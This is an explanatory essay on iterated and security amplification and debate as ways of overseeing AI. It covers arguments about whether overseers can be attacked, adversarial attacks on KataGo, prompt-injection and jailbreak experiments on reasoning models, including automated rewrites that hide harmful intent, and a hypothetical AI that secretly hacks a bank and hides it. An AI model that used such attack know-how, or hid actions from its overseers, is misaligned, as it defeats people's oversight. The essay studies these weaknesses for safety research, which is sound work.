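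Yudkowsky then applied the objection to human weaknesses. Suppose each member has an IQ of 90 and lasts for one day, but the group as a whole is much smarter. If training rewards the group for high ratings from its members, he would expect it to hack them, because people like that "are not secure systems". The attack comes from inside the group, so keeping hostile documents out would not prevent it. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimisation, and that this would put the project "back to square one". He thought their real disagreement was over how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

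Yudkowsky also questioned where a group's standards come from. He imagined a Go-playing network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, but has no outside score to correct it. Training it to imitate its own longer runs would improve it only as far as its own evaluations allowed. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believed that people eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face. The recursive argument doesn't support this belief, because it is about how hard an attack is to find, and an overseer could be completely secure and still settle on a wrong answer.

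The five conditions also leave out the copying between rounds. Each member of the second group is a trained imitation of the first group, and the simplest attack on the second group is harder to find only if each member is as secure as the first group was. Yudkowsky liked the idea of exact imitation, since an exact copy of a good person has the same properties as that person, but he thought it would take an extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI system to produce one. A copy that merely seems human to people could have any flaw that people can't detect. He compared this to asking for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it isn't also secretly sending mobile phone signals.

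Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. His plan relied on informed oversight by a smarter overseer, and on other methods of looking for situations where the model would fail badly. He said that if someone convinced him either part was impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed. The smarter overseer is the amplified group from the previous round, so a weakness that survived one round could affect the oversight in the next.

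Yudkowsky also distrusted the recursion itself. He thought that anyone who could check individual steps of reasoning for properties that add up to a safe and intelligent whole would already know how to build a safe AI system directly. Christiano largely accepted this. He agreed that any safe form of amplification could probably also yield a safe AI system without repeated training, although that system would need a huge amount of computing power, and he called this a great reason to think that amplification will be hard. Repeated training still matters because it can make such a system practical. In Go, a search that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power already existed in principle, but programmers still needed repeated training to get a strong player that they could run.

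At the end of the exchange MIRI published, Yudkowsky doubted the approach could work for anyone who didn't already have a safe superintelligence. Christiano considered the difficulties legitimate and agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of them, but thought most other approaches would face them too. Neither showed whether a group could meet the condition.

The hardest problem may be that two of the conditions conflict. When a query is split into simpler pieces, each piece has to leave out enough that the worker can't guess where it came from. But to keep the group from doing something harmful, the workers have to recognise when a series of innocent questions is leading somewhere dangerous, which requires knowing where the questions came from. Other workers could examine the whole series, but they would have to use pointers or read something complex enough to harm them. Christiano later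 relied heavily on what the group knows collectively. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he defined a property called ascription universality, which a question-answering system has if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether an idealised tree of humans has this property. If it does, the group as a whole could know what a process inside it was doing even though no single worker knew.

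## What is lost when the overseer sees only small inputs

The recursive argument relies on limiting what workers read to protect them, but the same limit removes much of what makes a human worth consulting. Early descriptions of amplification gave H up to a day with the whole tram contract, while security amplification gives H only a few words of it. William Saunders thought readers were confusing these two versions, and he distinguished them in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018).

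In his terms, a high-bandwidth overseer is a person with between 15 minutes and a day to deal with an input. They read as much of it as time allows, hand out subtasks in ordinary language and read the replies. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a finite set small enough for people to check for attacks. This limit covers replies from other workers as well as the original question, so workers must pass along anything larger as a pointer, without reading it.

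The high-bandwidth version is easier to believe in, because its workers bring common sense to their tasks and Saunders thought researchers could already build some form of it. But one corrupted copy can easily corrupt others, and each extra copy adds another chance for corruption to start. Saunders took Christiano to think that such a system would probably go wrong after enough rounds, unless special training made the distilled model behave well even in the worst case. Saunders worried that people found the high-bandwidth version plausible and took Christiano's optimism as further support for it, when that optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth version.

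### Replacing the human with a table

Christiano felt safe with about 10⁸ possible queries and unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders estimated how much an overseer could see at each end of that range.

| Kind of input | With 10⁸ possibilities | With 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
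| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

The word counts in the last row look too high. They imply about 2.6 bits per word, but a common estimate for English is around one bit per character, which would allow roughly 5 to 18 words. Under either estimate, the overseer sees a phrase at the cautious end of the range and about a sentence at the other.

Because the set is finite, someone could record H's reply to every input and then replace H with the list. (If H's replies vary, the list can include several replies to each input.) For 10⁸ inputs, this would be a lot of work but is imaginable. A table with 10³⁰ entries could exist only in principle, but that is enough for the argument. Any reason to doubt that copies of a lookup table could do a task, however many work together, is also a reason to doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

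Such a table can still be intelligent, because it holds the replies of a thoughtful person, and Saunders suggested that a community of AI researchers could spend a long time preparing that person for the difficult entries. But the person has to give each reply without knowing the case it will be used in. If the right reading of one clause depends on another clause 40 pages later, the group has to make the connection through how it combines entries.

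Dai asked why the overseer should still be human. If H applies fixed instructions to fragments, he argued, H is a "human transistor", and programmers might as well write the algorithm themselves. Christiano saw two advantages in his scheme. Amplification might make a working but hopelessly slow algorithm fast enough to compete, and a person who sees only small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code. He thought the gain in speed mattered more, but Dai pointed out that this only justifies using amplification, not using a human.

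The better argument for using a human is that some replies are easy for a person to give but tedious to program. In one of Christiano's examples, a worker is asked to list facts that relate humans, age and the ocean, and answers that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. A person can produce many such facts without preparation, and the question is short enough to be safe for them to read.

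### A translator who never sees a sentence

Some of what H knows will be lost in the division into small entries. Dai's example was translation. Suppose a translator has learned from many paired French and English phrases to predict one from the other, but can use this skill only by applying it to a sentence. The French word "on", for instance, can mean "we", "people" or "someone", and she picks the right one by intuition. If she sees the word alone, she is no better off than the worker who saw only "still", and she can't write down the rule for other workers because she doesn't know it.

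Christiano thought that workers could instead translate by turning the French text into a representation of its meaning, then turning that representation into English. The representation would grow richer in later rounds until it covered connotation too. The parse of Dai's sentence about undisciplined children was an example of the first step. Christiano was confident because of a game in which someone names a task that seems hard to split and he suggests a way to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck. The game is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it produces a sensible list of subtasks but no translation to compare with the translator's own.

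Christiano also accepted that some skills would disappear. In *Universality and security amplification*, he proposes to keep splitting tasks even if translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may be unable to translate French and have nothing better to suggest than using a dictionary. He calls the result an impoverished overseer, one who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

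A system that has lost its knowledge of French could relearn it from dictionaries, translated texts or human experts, and store what it learns in a memory as rich as anything ordinary training would have produced. These sources could contain attacks, so the system would have to weigh the benefit of each against the risk. Christiano claims only that this approach may separate the danger of attacks from the problem of training the system.

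Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that relearning has the original problem. The system may corrupt human experts by showing them large inputs and then learn from the corrupted experts, but if it shows them fragments, it learns only what they can do with fragments. He also doubted that amplification would add much at this stage, because workers contribute little if they can only follow instructions literally, and engineers could train a model directly on the outside sources.

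The dilemma is fairly mild for translation, because plenty of translated text already exists and nobody has to show an expert anything new. It is more serious for skills that leave no such record. Dai's main concern was one of these skills, helpfulness, and he used translation as an analogy for it.

To split a request well, H has to understand what the person meant, know how to do what they asked, and see which ways of doing it keep them in control. When Dai tried to describe how he helps someone, he said he builds a picture of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, uses it to interpret the request, and then balances the request against the person's values and need to stay in control. He does much of this without being able to put it into words. An overseer who lacked this understanding would take requests too literally and wouldn't notice, because someone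 with a shallow grasp of a language often can't see that a sentence is ambiguous.

Dai described a case in which he asks an AI system to make him some money and it hacks undetectably into his bank, without knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence that is easy to avoid. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the system hid the hack because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. The impoverished overseer has to avoid that kind of concealment from the start, but Christiano can tolerate some clumsiness while its other skills improve. Dai accepted that he had read more into the word "corrigible" than Christiano intended, and Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

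The clarification answers only part of Dai's objection. An overseer who never deceives people can still do a lot of damage by misunderstanding them, and Dai's argument about literal-mindedness suggests this would happen often.

### Settling a picture with one pixel

Vision looks like an even harder case than translation, since people recognise a cat without knowing how. Christiano explored this case with a game inspired by Irving's thinking about debate. Two debaters tell a judge what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. He supports this by saying that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at about 60 degrees. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at.

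After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Amplification can follow the same chain in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat, so he took the game as strong evidence that amplification can classify images. Three informal rounds are a small sample, but they show how an overseer who sees almost none of a picture could settle a question about the whole.

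Dai's counterexample was two people who look alike. Their acquaintances can reliably tell photographs of them apart but can't say from memory how they differ. An honest debater has no feature like the pointy ears to start from, or at least none that the judge would recognise as a reason.

The debater might still find a measurable difference, such as the ratio of nose width to the distance between the eyes. The judge could check that ratio pixel by pixel, but would also need to know which proportions belong to which person. If labelled photographs of both people exist, workers can measure those too. But if the only record is an acquaintance's memory, which the acquaintance can use only by looking at a whole face, the tree cannot access it. So the counterexample is strongest where a human is the only source of the information, which may well be true of what H knows about being helpful.

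### Universality and the core for reasoning

How much these losses matter depends on what many copies of the impoverished overseer can still do together. Christiano calls an overseer universal if enough copies of it, suitably organised, can reach arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. (This is a different property from ascription universality.) A universal group may be unable to do things that one ordinary person can do, such as speak French, but it must always be possible to improve its reasoning by adding enough copies.

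Christiano needs workers whose own replies lead the group to better methods, without an outside programmer and without any loss of cooperation in the process. A weaker form of universality is easy to achieve, since suitable workers can run any program that someone gives them, but the reasoning then comes from the program rather than the workers.

If the impoverished overseer is universal, the simple queries and H's replies to them form what *Universality and security amplification* calls a "core" for reasoning. The group could produce behaviour of any sophistication by consulting this table enough times. If humans are universal at all, some core must exist, because it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. That core would be useless for security, since it would also include every attack a person can put into words. Finding a small core is the hard part, and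 Christiano thinks it requires a better understanding of intelligence.

He thought that if amplification worked well, it was about equally likely to use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy one learned from humans. An explicit core would be much easier to analyse and perhaps to verify. He expected it to automate the process by which people answer philosophical questions, such as which theory of decision-making is right, rather than to contain the answers. He thought MIRI-style research was most likely to be valuable if it found such a core.

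In the discussion of Dai's post, Christiano hoped that, as the group grows, a core would do nothing to undermine the user's control and would become more competent, including at modelling the user and detecting ambiguity. He was not optimistic about finding a small core that was already good at those tasks. Dai thought this left a dangerous intermediate period. Until the system had learned to model people about as well as a typical human does, it would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano wasn't convinced, because he saw modelling the user as only one of many things that affect an assistant's safety, and he expected the trained model's capacity to matter more than the limits of its starting point.

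Saunders became more nervous about the plan. With a high-bandwidth overseer, developers can leave a difficult decision until it arises, give a competent person a summary and rely on their judgment, whereas with a low-bandwidth overseer they have to work out beforehand how small entries could combine into good judgment. He no longer thought it accurate to say that the AI system learns to reason from humans, because humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the system would learn from that.

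One commenter thought this overstated the contrast, since a person who solves a maths problem in steps is no less human than one who sees the answer intuitively. The commenter also argued that when people prefer explicit reasoning to their own intuition, the explicit reasoning is generally better. Dai agreed, but he was concerned that low-bandwidth workers have to reason explicitly even where people think intuition does better.

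Saunders saw the two kinds of overseer as ends of a trade-off between security and competence. Showing workers very little may make them secure, but it may also leave them incompetent. He was unsure whether any point in between would be both secure and competent enough.

### Subtasks that are harder than the task

A universal overseer could still be useless in practice if its steps are too hard to learn. In 2018, machine-learning systems could learn to translate from pairs of sentences. Christiano's method of translating through meanings also required them to learn linguistics, and Dai knew of no system that could apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. Language models have since become much better at explaining grammar and idiom, so the example is dated, but the same difficulty could arise wherever people can do or measure something they can't yet explain.

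This matters because of distillation. The full tree can use an exorbitant amount of computation because a model only has to learn its results. But the model has to learn the subtasks as well as the final answer, and if it can't learn one of them, everything that depends on that subtask can't be completed either. Christiano agreed that learning the whole set of subtasks can't be much harder than learning the original task.

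Dai's clearest example was a system that predicts some property of a molecule. A model might learn to predict it from laboratory measurements. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would instead set a simulation as a subtask, which is much harder to learn than the prediction, and an overseer who doesn't would first have to invent quantum mechanics.

Christiano answered that the group only has to find whatever pattern lets an ordinary learning system make the prediction, not do quantum mechanics. The pattern may have no structure that anyone can explain, in which case somebody has to argue that a rule that happens to work is also safe. Dai asked why the group should look for such rules itself, when the overseer could train a separate model on the measurements and consult it in the next round. Christiano agreed that this might happen, but he thought the amplified group would still have to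 reproduce or check most of what the model was doing, or it couldn't oversee the model.

### Tracing a mistake through the tree

Dai's doubts about whether such a system could debug itself came from a comparison with neural networks. When a network translates a sentence badly, its training procedure calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts them all a little. A tree of workers can't be adjusted this way because H's replies don't change. Suppose a sentence has two meanings and the target language forces a choice between them. Two large branches of the tree each estimate how plausible one of the meanings is, and the system picks the wrong meaning. The fault could be almost anywhere in either branch.

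Saunders thought working backwards from the correct answer could imitate the network's procedure. Workers would visit each point only once, so the correction would take about as many steps as the original computation. But he conceded that trying different combinations of changes might take exponentially longer.

He illustrated a simpler kind of repair with a vase. A worker looks up the vase in the system's records, finds nothing, and the system breaks it. After someone complains, the system records that vases are breakable, and the same lookup leads to more care the next time. This works if the missing item is a fact somebody can state. Dai's harder case was a missing concept, such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it), which no worker would know to look up.

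Christiano wanted the system to make fewer errors than a conventionally trained one, not to correct them in the same way. He granted that some trial and error is unavoidable. If someone seals a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box, the only way to learn what it does may eventually be to guess and check. But he was wary of searching for trees that perform well in tests, because that would bring back the usual dangers of machine learning.

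### Letting a high-bandwidth system design the core

Unaided humans may not be clever enough to design a core for reasoning or to fill the overseer's role with only small inputs. One proposal in the discussion of Saunders's post was to build a high-bandwidth system first, then have it construct the core or oversee the low-bandwidth system. The high-bandwidth system might finish this one job before an input corrupted it. People might also be able to check the core even if they could not have designed it.

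The high-bandwidth system that designs the core may already be corrupt. If a harmful input has corrupted it, the supposed core it produces could contain the same input and corrupt the people who check it by hand.

One answer was to keep the designer small. Perhaps a tree of 10²⁰ steps would very probably go wrong, but one of 10¹⁵ steps would not and would still be large enough for the job. If each step had an independent chance of one in 10¹⁷ of starting a corruption, the smaller tree would fail about 1% of the time, while the larger one would suffer about a thousand corruptions on average. This works for accidental corruptions, but keeping the tree small doesn't help if the design task itself leads H into a systematic error, because even a small tree would reach that error.

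The checkers could protect themselves by reading the proposed table one entry at a time. If small inputs are safe, no single entry could corrupt them. But harmless entries, like harmless workers, can combine into a harmful whole, and the checkers wouldn't see the harm by reading each entry separately.

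## Experiments on whether recursion makes systems harder to attack

No published experiment seems to have tested security amplification directly. A direct test would measure how much effort it takes to find an attack on an overseer, then on a group of its copies, and then on a model trained to imitate that group. The closest evidence comes from Go programs that learn from their own searches, language models that reason longer before answering, and groups of people who each see one step of an argument.

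### Go programs that learn from their own search

KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code is public. It learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, the program that Cotra compared to amplification. A search finds better moves than the neural network would pick alone, the network learns to predict those moves, and the next search uses the improved network. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation.

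Repeating this cycle did not make KataGo secure, even though it had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days and played far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked it by training a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

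The first adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training computation and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

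Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Christiano had hoped for security against attackers no smarter than the best available AI, but these adversaries are far worse at Go than the program they beat.

More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The cyclic adversary won every game when KataGo did not search. It won 97% when KataGo searched for 4,096 steps (called visits) per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer, and the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

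This is probably because the search relies on the network to choose which continuations to explore and to evaluate them. If the network misjudges rings in nearly every position, more visits mostly repeat the mistake until the search is deep enough to reach the capture itself. Training also doesn't correct the mistake if KataGo rarely reaches such positions in self-play.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

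*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which started a small share of training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. In the second, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the problem by giving too much weight to local patterns. The table gives results for the first two defences against adversaries trained to beat them, with undefended KataGo for comparison.

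| Defence | Adversary | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| 5 months of cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| 1 year of cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| 1.4 years of cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
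| Nine rounds | Final adversary from the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained "atari" adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

The transformer lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a hybrid of the two network types significantly reduced the cyclic attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. But Tseng and colleagues note that the hybrid remained vulnerable, and that its developers tested it on positions from the existing attack. In experiments by Tseng's team, defences that handled an existing attack well failed against a new one.

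Most of the new attacks were similar to the earlier ones. They still captured a ring of stones, with differences in its size or contents that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo's developer made the same point about the "atari" and transformer attacks in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. A "gift" attack worked differently, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits against the version with a year of extra training. This supports Dai's doubt that a red team's discoveries will protect a system from an attacker who searches differently.

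The last row of the table is the most encouraging. After the nine rounds, an adversary needed slightly more than four times as much computation to beat a defender that searched four times as much, mainly because each practice game took more computation. Against a defender using 4,096 visits, the adversary's training stalled with hardly any wins. Search can therefore make a particular attack much harder. But the final adversary from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of games against a defender using 65,536 visits.

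Tseng and colleagues also proposed a measure close to what security amplification needs. It compares how quickly more search improves a program's results against an adversary with how quickly it improves them against a copy of the program whose search stays fixed. None of the defended programs did well on it against the strongest adversaries.

Great skill on ordinary cases does not imply safety on unusual ones, and that lesson should carry over to human judgment. KataGo's specific weakness does not carry over, because amateurs almost always avoid these blunders. The comparison with meta-execution is also loose, because KataGo's network evaluates whole boards, whereas meta-execution would split the board into small questions, such as how many free points a group of stones has left. A worker could answer that question correctly without forming any impression of the ring.

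The attacker in Go could also play any number of games against the real target, which an attacker of H would be unable to do. But the defending program could learn from every successful attack, because each one showed up as a loss. When a contract summary misleads H, there may be no comparable signal that the attack succeeded.

### Longer reasoning in language models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more. This resembles amplification because the model builds on its own earlier work, but each step can draw on the whole problem. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether longer reasoning made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did not train the models on the attacks.

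The clearest gains came on tasks with an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42 or give the right answer plus one. In another, a web page contained the answer to a factual question along with planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". For an attack of fixed strength, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Defeating stronger attacks took more reasoning. A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, because the model needed it to work out what the attacker wanted.

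When the requests were for harmful information, though, an automated attacker that could rewrite each request up to 25 times usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. It often removed the stated bad intention, so that a request for help hiding a harmful plan became a general question about privacy tools. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to their scoring than to the model, since a helpful answer to the rewritten question might not break any rule. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it can't determine what an unclear rule forbids. An overseer judging questions of value would face the same limit.

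OpenAI also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Doubling the number of attempts is useful, but security amplification is supposed to multiply the difficulty in every round.

Another attack gets the model to think less. An amplification tree could have a similar weakness if an input convinced the top worker that a question was too easy to need delegating.

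*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 12 openly available models, forcing them to stop reasoning after between 100 and 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Longer reasoning also made it better at not revealing a secret contained in its instructions. As in OpenAI's experiments, refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

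The pattern reversed when they examined the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. A 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning was free of the planted task about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time at 16,000. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the probability that harmful text appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

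1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If p is one in 10,000, the chance that harmful text appears somewhere in the reasoning is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Harmful text in the reasoning need not affect the answer, and it may not matter if nobody else reads it. But in amplification, other workers read the intermediate messages.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added more robustness when the underlying model was already more robust, and that differences in model size did not explain the result. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble something in the training data. The finding fits Christiano's view that security amplification needs a reasonably secure starting point. It also suggests that extra computation would help the least secure overseers the least.

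More recent models still have this problem. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) challenged nine leading reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most were significantly more consistent than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and going along with social pressure accounted for half of the failures. In both cases the model abandons a correct answer when challenged, and more reasoning gives it more opportunities to do so.

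### People who each see one step

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an experiment closer to Christiano's proposal, in which the workers were people and some participants deliberately supported false claims. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, could reply only with quotations.

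The judges had not read the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence for it. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed. For the results in the table, Ought chose the most favourable settings for combining the estimates that kept at least 80% of accepted claims true.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
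|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method did only slightly better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right about 51% of the time. The largest trees accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings lowered accuracy to 55%. Ought could not tell whether the larger trees were really better than the smaller ones.

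Under another setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the review's references to "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation could easily show this. An expert could therefore mislead the judges with accurate quotations, because the step they saw did not include the information that would have corrected them.

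This is the same conflict between security and context, now with real people. Ought did not compare the judges with people who saw the whole argument, so the result doesn't show that splitting the argument made judges easier to fool. That comparison would be the most useful for security amplification. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Dai called the results inconclusive and reported finding no later ones.

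### Weaknesses that learning adds

Even if splitting questions protected people perfectly, distillation could introduce weaknesses that no person has. A model learns from limited examples, and many rules fit them equally well. Suppose the contracts in X's training data have a "rolling stock" heading exactly when they include trams. X may learn to look for the heading, while H reads the list beneath it. The two agree on every training example, but a manufacturer can fool X by adding an empty heading that would not fool H.

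The next round builds its overseer from copies of X. Suppose the simplest attack on H has a complexity of 30 bits and splitting raises this to 32, but X has a new flaw that a 25-bit attack can exploit. The next group of copies then starts from 25 bits. At a gain of two bits per round, it would take four more rounds to get past 32, assuming no later distillation adds another flaw.

Such flaws occur in Go programs and can be hard to remove. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if it never makes a serious mistake that a person of ordinary skill would consistently avoid, and no program they tested met this standard. Wang and colleagues found that the attack on KataGo's latest network did not transfer well to a much earlier version, which suggests that weaknesses can change or appear as training continues.

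Using several differently trained models might help, since each could have different flaws. An adversary trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But a human expert who had studied the adversary's games could beat Leela Zero with the same attack, so the programs shared the underlying weakness. An attacker who adapts to all the models together may get past every one of them.

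In ordinary training, people can often repair a flaw of this kind by rating the bad outputs it causes. This may need a lot of extra data, but it works as long as the raters can recognise a bad output, which they can't do for the questions amplification is meant to answer.

### Answering "I don't know"

In one proposed defence, the model X would imitate H on inputs it can handle and answer "I don't know" to anything suspicious. Amplification would then break the difficult input into parts that X can answer. This is a weaker requirement than full robustness, because X only has to recognise unusual inputs, not answer them correctly.

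A successful attack often leaves the model confident. While KataGo estimated a 99% chance of winning, its confidence would have given no reason to abstain. Li and colleagues tested a defence that uses a model's confidence in its earlier answers to help it resist pressure. The defence had worked on ordinary language models but failed on reasoning models, because their long reasoning made them overconfident. Random confidence values worked better than the measured ones. An attacker who can test inputs can also search for ones that fool the model without triggering an abstention.

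Signs other than confidence may be more reliable. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor could detect the attack that makes a model think less, because the model uses unusually little computation. This doesn't require checking whether the answer is right. But it works only for attacks that noticeably shorten the model's reasoning, and in most of their experiments the attacks did not have this effect.

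Ought's strictest settings kept out nearly all false claims but also rejected most true ones. A model that abstained as readily would leave much of the work undone. If the parts of a question it declined still looked suspicious to every copy of X, they would eventually reach H, who would then see a far higher proportion of attacks than before.

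## Debate rules that tolerate wrong answers from the judge

In amplification, H's helpers are copies of H with the same weaknesses, whereas in debate each side gains by exposing the other's tricks. Suppose Alice shows H an official-looking table in which the price of the tram line includes the trams. Bob can point out that the manufacturer drew up the table, that H tends to trust such tables, and that the signed contract gives a different figure. H may still find the table convincing but now has a reason to open the contract. If exposing tricks reliably wins debates, training gives Alice little reason to use them.

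This only helps if H can act on the warning. In the prime-counting game, Bob can offer two factors of c, the composite number that the judge mistakes for a prime, and a judge who can multiply will see the mistake. But if the judge multiplies them, gets c, and still calls c prime, Bob has no further argument to offer. A warning may also depend on a concept H lacks. And Alice can issue her own warnings, for example that Bob's contract is a forgery, so H has to choose between their warnings using the same vulnerable judgment.

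One critic of debate doubted that two superhuman debaters would teach the judge subtle truths, and expected them to compete at manipulation instead. A supporter replied that in a recursive debate, where the agents keep narrowing the dispute to a smaller claim, a debater loses if a single inconsistency is exposed, so it can't bury one among other claims. This is an advantage over ordinary human debates, but the judge still has to recognise the inconsistency.

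### Allowing for a small share of errors

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed rules that could work even when nobody can warn the judge. He was then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches risks from advanced AI. His model treats H as an oracle that takes a question and returns an answer, which may vary because a person can answer the same question differently on different days. M(H) is a computation that consults H, typically a tree with H's answers at the leaves. It is too large to run in full, so a debate is meant to determine its result by following one path through the tree.

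Theories of debate usually assume that M(H) itself gives good answers. This is a strong assumption if H makes mistakes. M can remove random errors by asking often enough, but it can only get round a systematic error by finding a different question that bears on the same fact. Irving thought this was a lot to ask of M. He suggested starting from a computation that would be safe if H made only random errors, and adding an explicit assumption about the systematic ones. If μ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

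Pr(H answers x wrongly) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Nobody has to know where the errors are. (If people do know that H is bad at, say, long division, they can give H a calculator.)

Irving then let Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate needs H's answer to one of these questions, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.

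If Alice's claim is false and only H's errors support it, Bob can replace exactly those wrong answers with the right ones, without having to persuade H of anything. But a dishonest Bob can replace right answers too, so Alice needs an argument that still holds after any changes he is allowed to make. If both have unlimited computing power, she can win if and only if such an argument exists.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε = 0.001, so Bob may rewrite the answer to one of them. Alice claims that the quoted price includes the trams, and her case depends entirely on H's reading of clause 12. Bob rewrites that answer and wins, even if Alice is right. If any two of clause 12, the delivery schedule and the manufacturer's invoice would settle the matter, she does better to ask H about all three, because Bob can change only one answer and the other two still support her.

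The three answers have to be independent. If the schedule and the invoice both depend on a definition on page 3, Bob can remove both supports by rewriting H's reading of that definition. Asking about clause 12 three times doesn't help either, because Bob can rewrite the answer every time. Alice can also lose if H makes a mistake on its own. If H misreads the invoice and Bob rewrites the answer about clause 12, she loses two to one despite being right. She would need five answers to withstand both errors, or enough knowledge of H to avoid the questions H gets wrong.

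The table gives the smallest majority that survives Bob's changes if H's own answers all favour Alice.

| Equally likely questions | ε | Answers Bob may rewrite | Independent answers Alice needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,001 |

Arguments that need every step to be right do badly under this rule. A chain of ten steps gives Bob ten places to break it, so Alice needs independent support for each step. Real debaters also have limited computing power, so Bob can reject only sets of questions he can describe efficiently. Irving expected something useful to remain true in that case, but he wasn't confident.

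### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

The rule is incomplete until someone specifies μ. It could be the natural distribution of questions people normally face, or the induced distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters put to H. These can be very different.

Suppose 500 in every million ordinary questions are about vehicle lists drafted under an old legal convention, and H misreads every one. If H makes no other mistakes, the error rate on ordinary questions is 0.05%, below an ε of 0.1%. But if Alice discovers the pattern during training, she can steer every debate towards a list of this kind. H is then wrong every time, although H's judgment hasn't changed. Irving concluded that a low error rate on natural questions isn't enough to make a debate safe.

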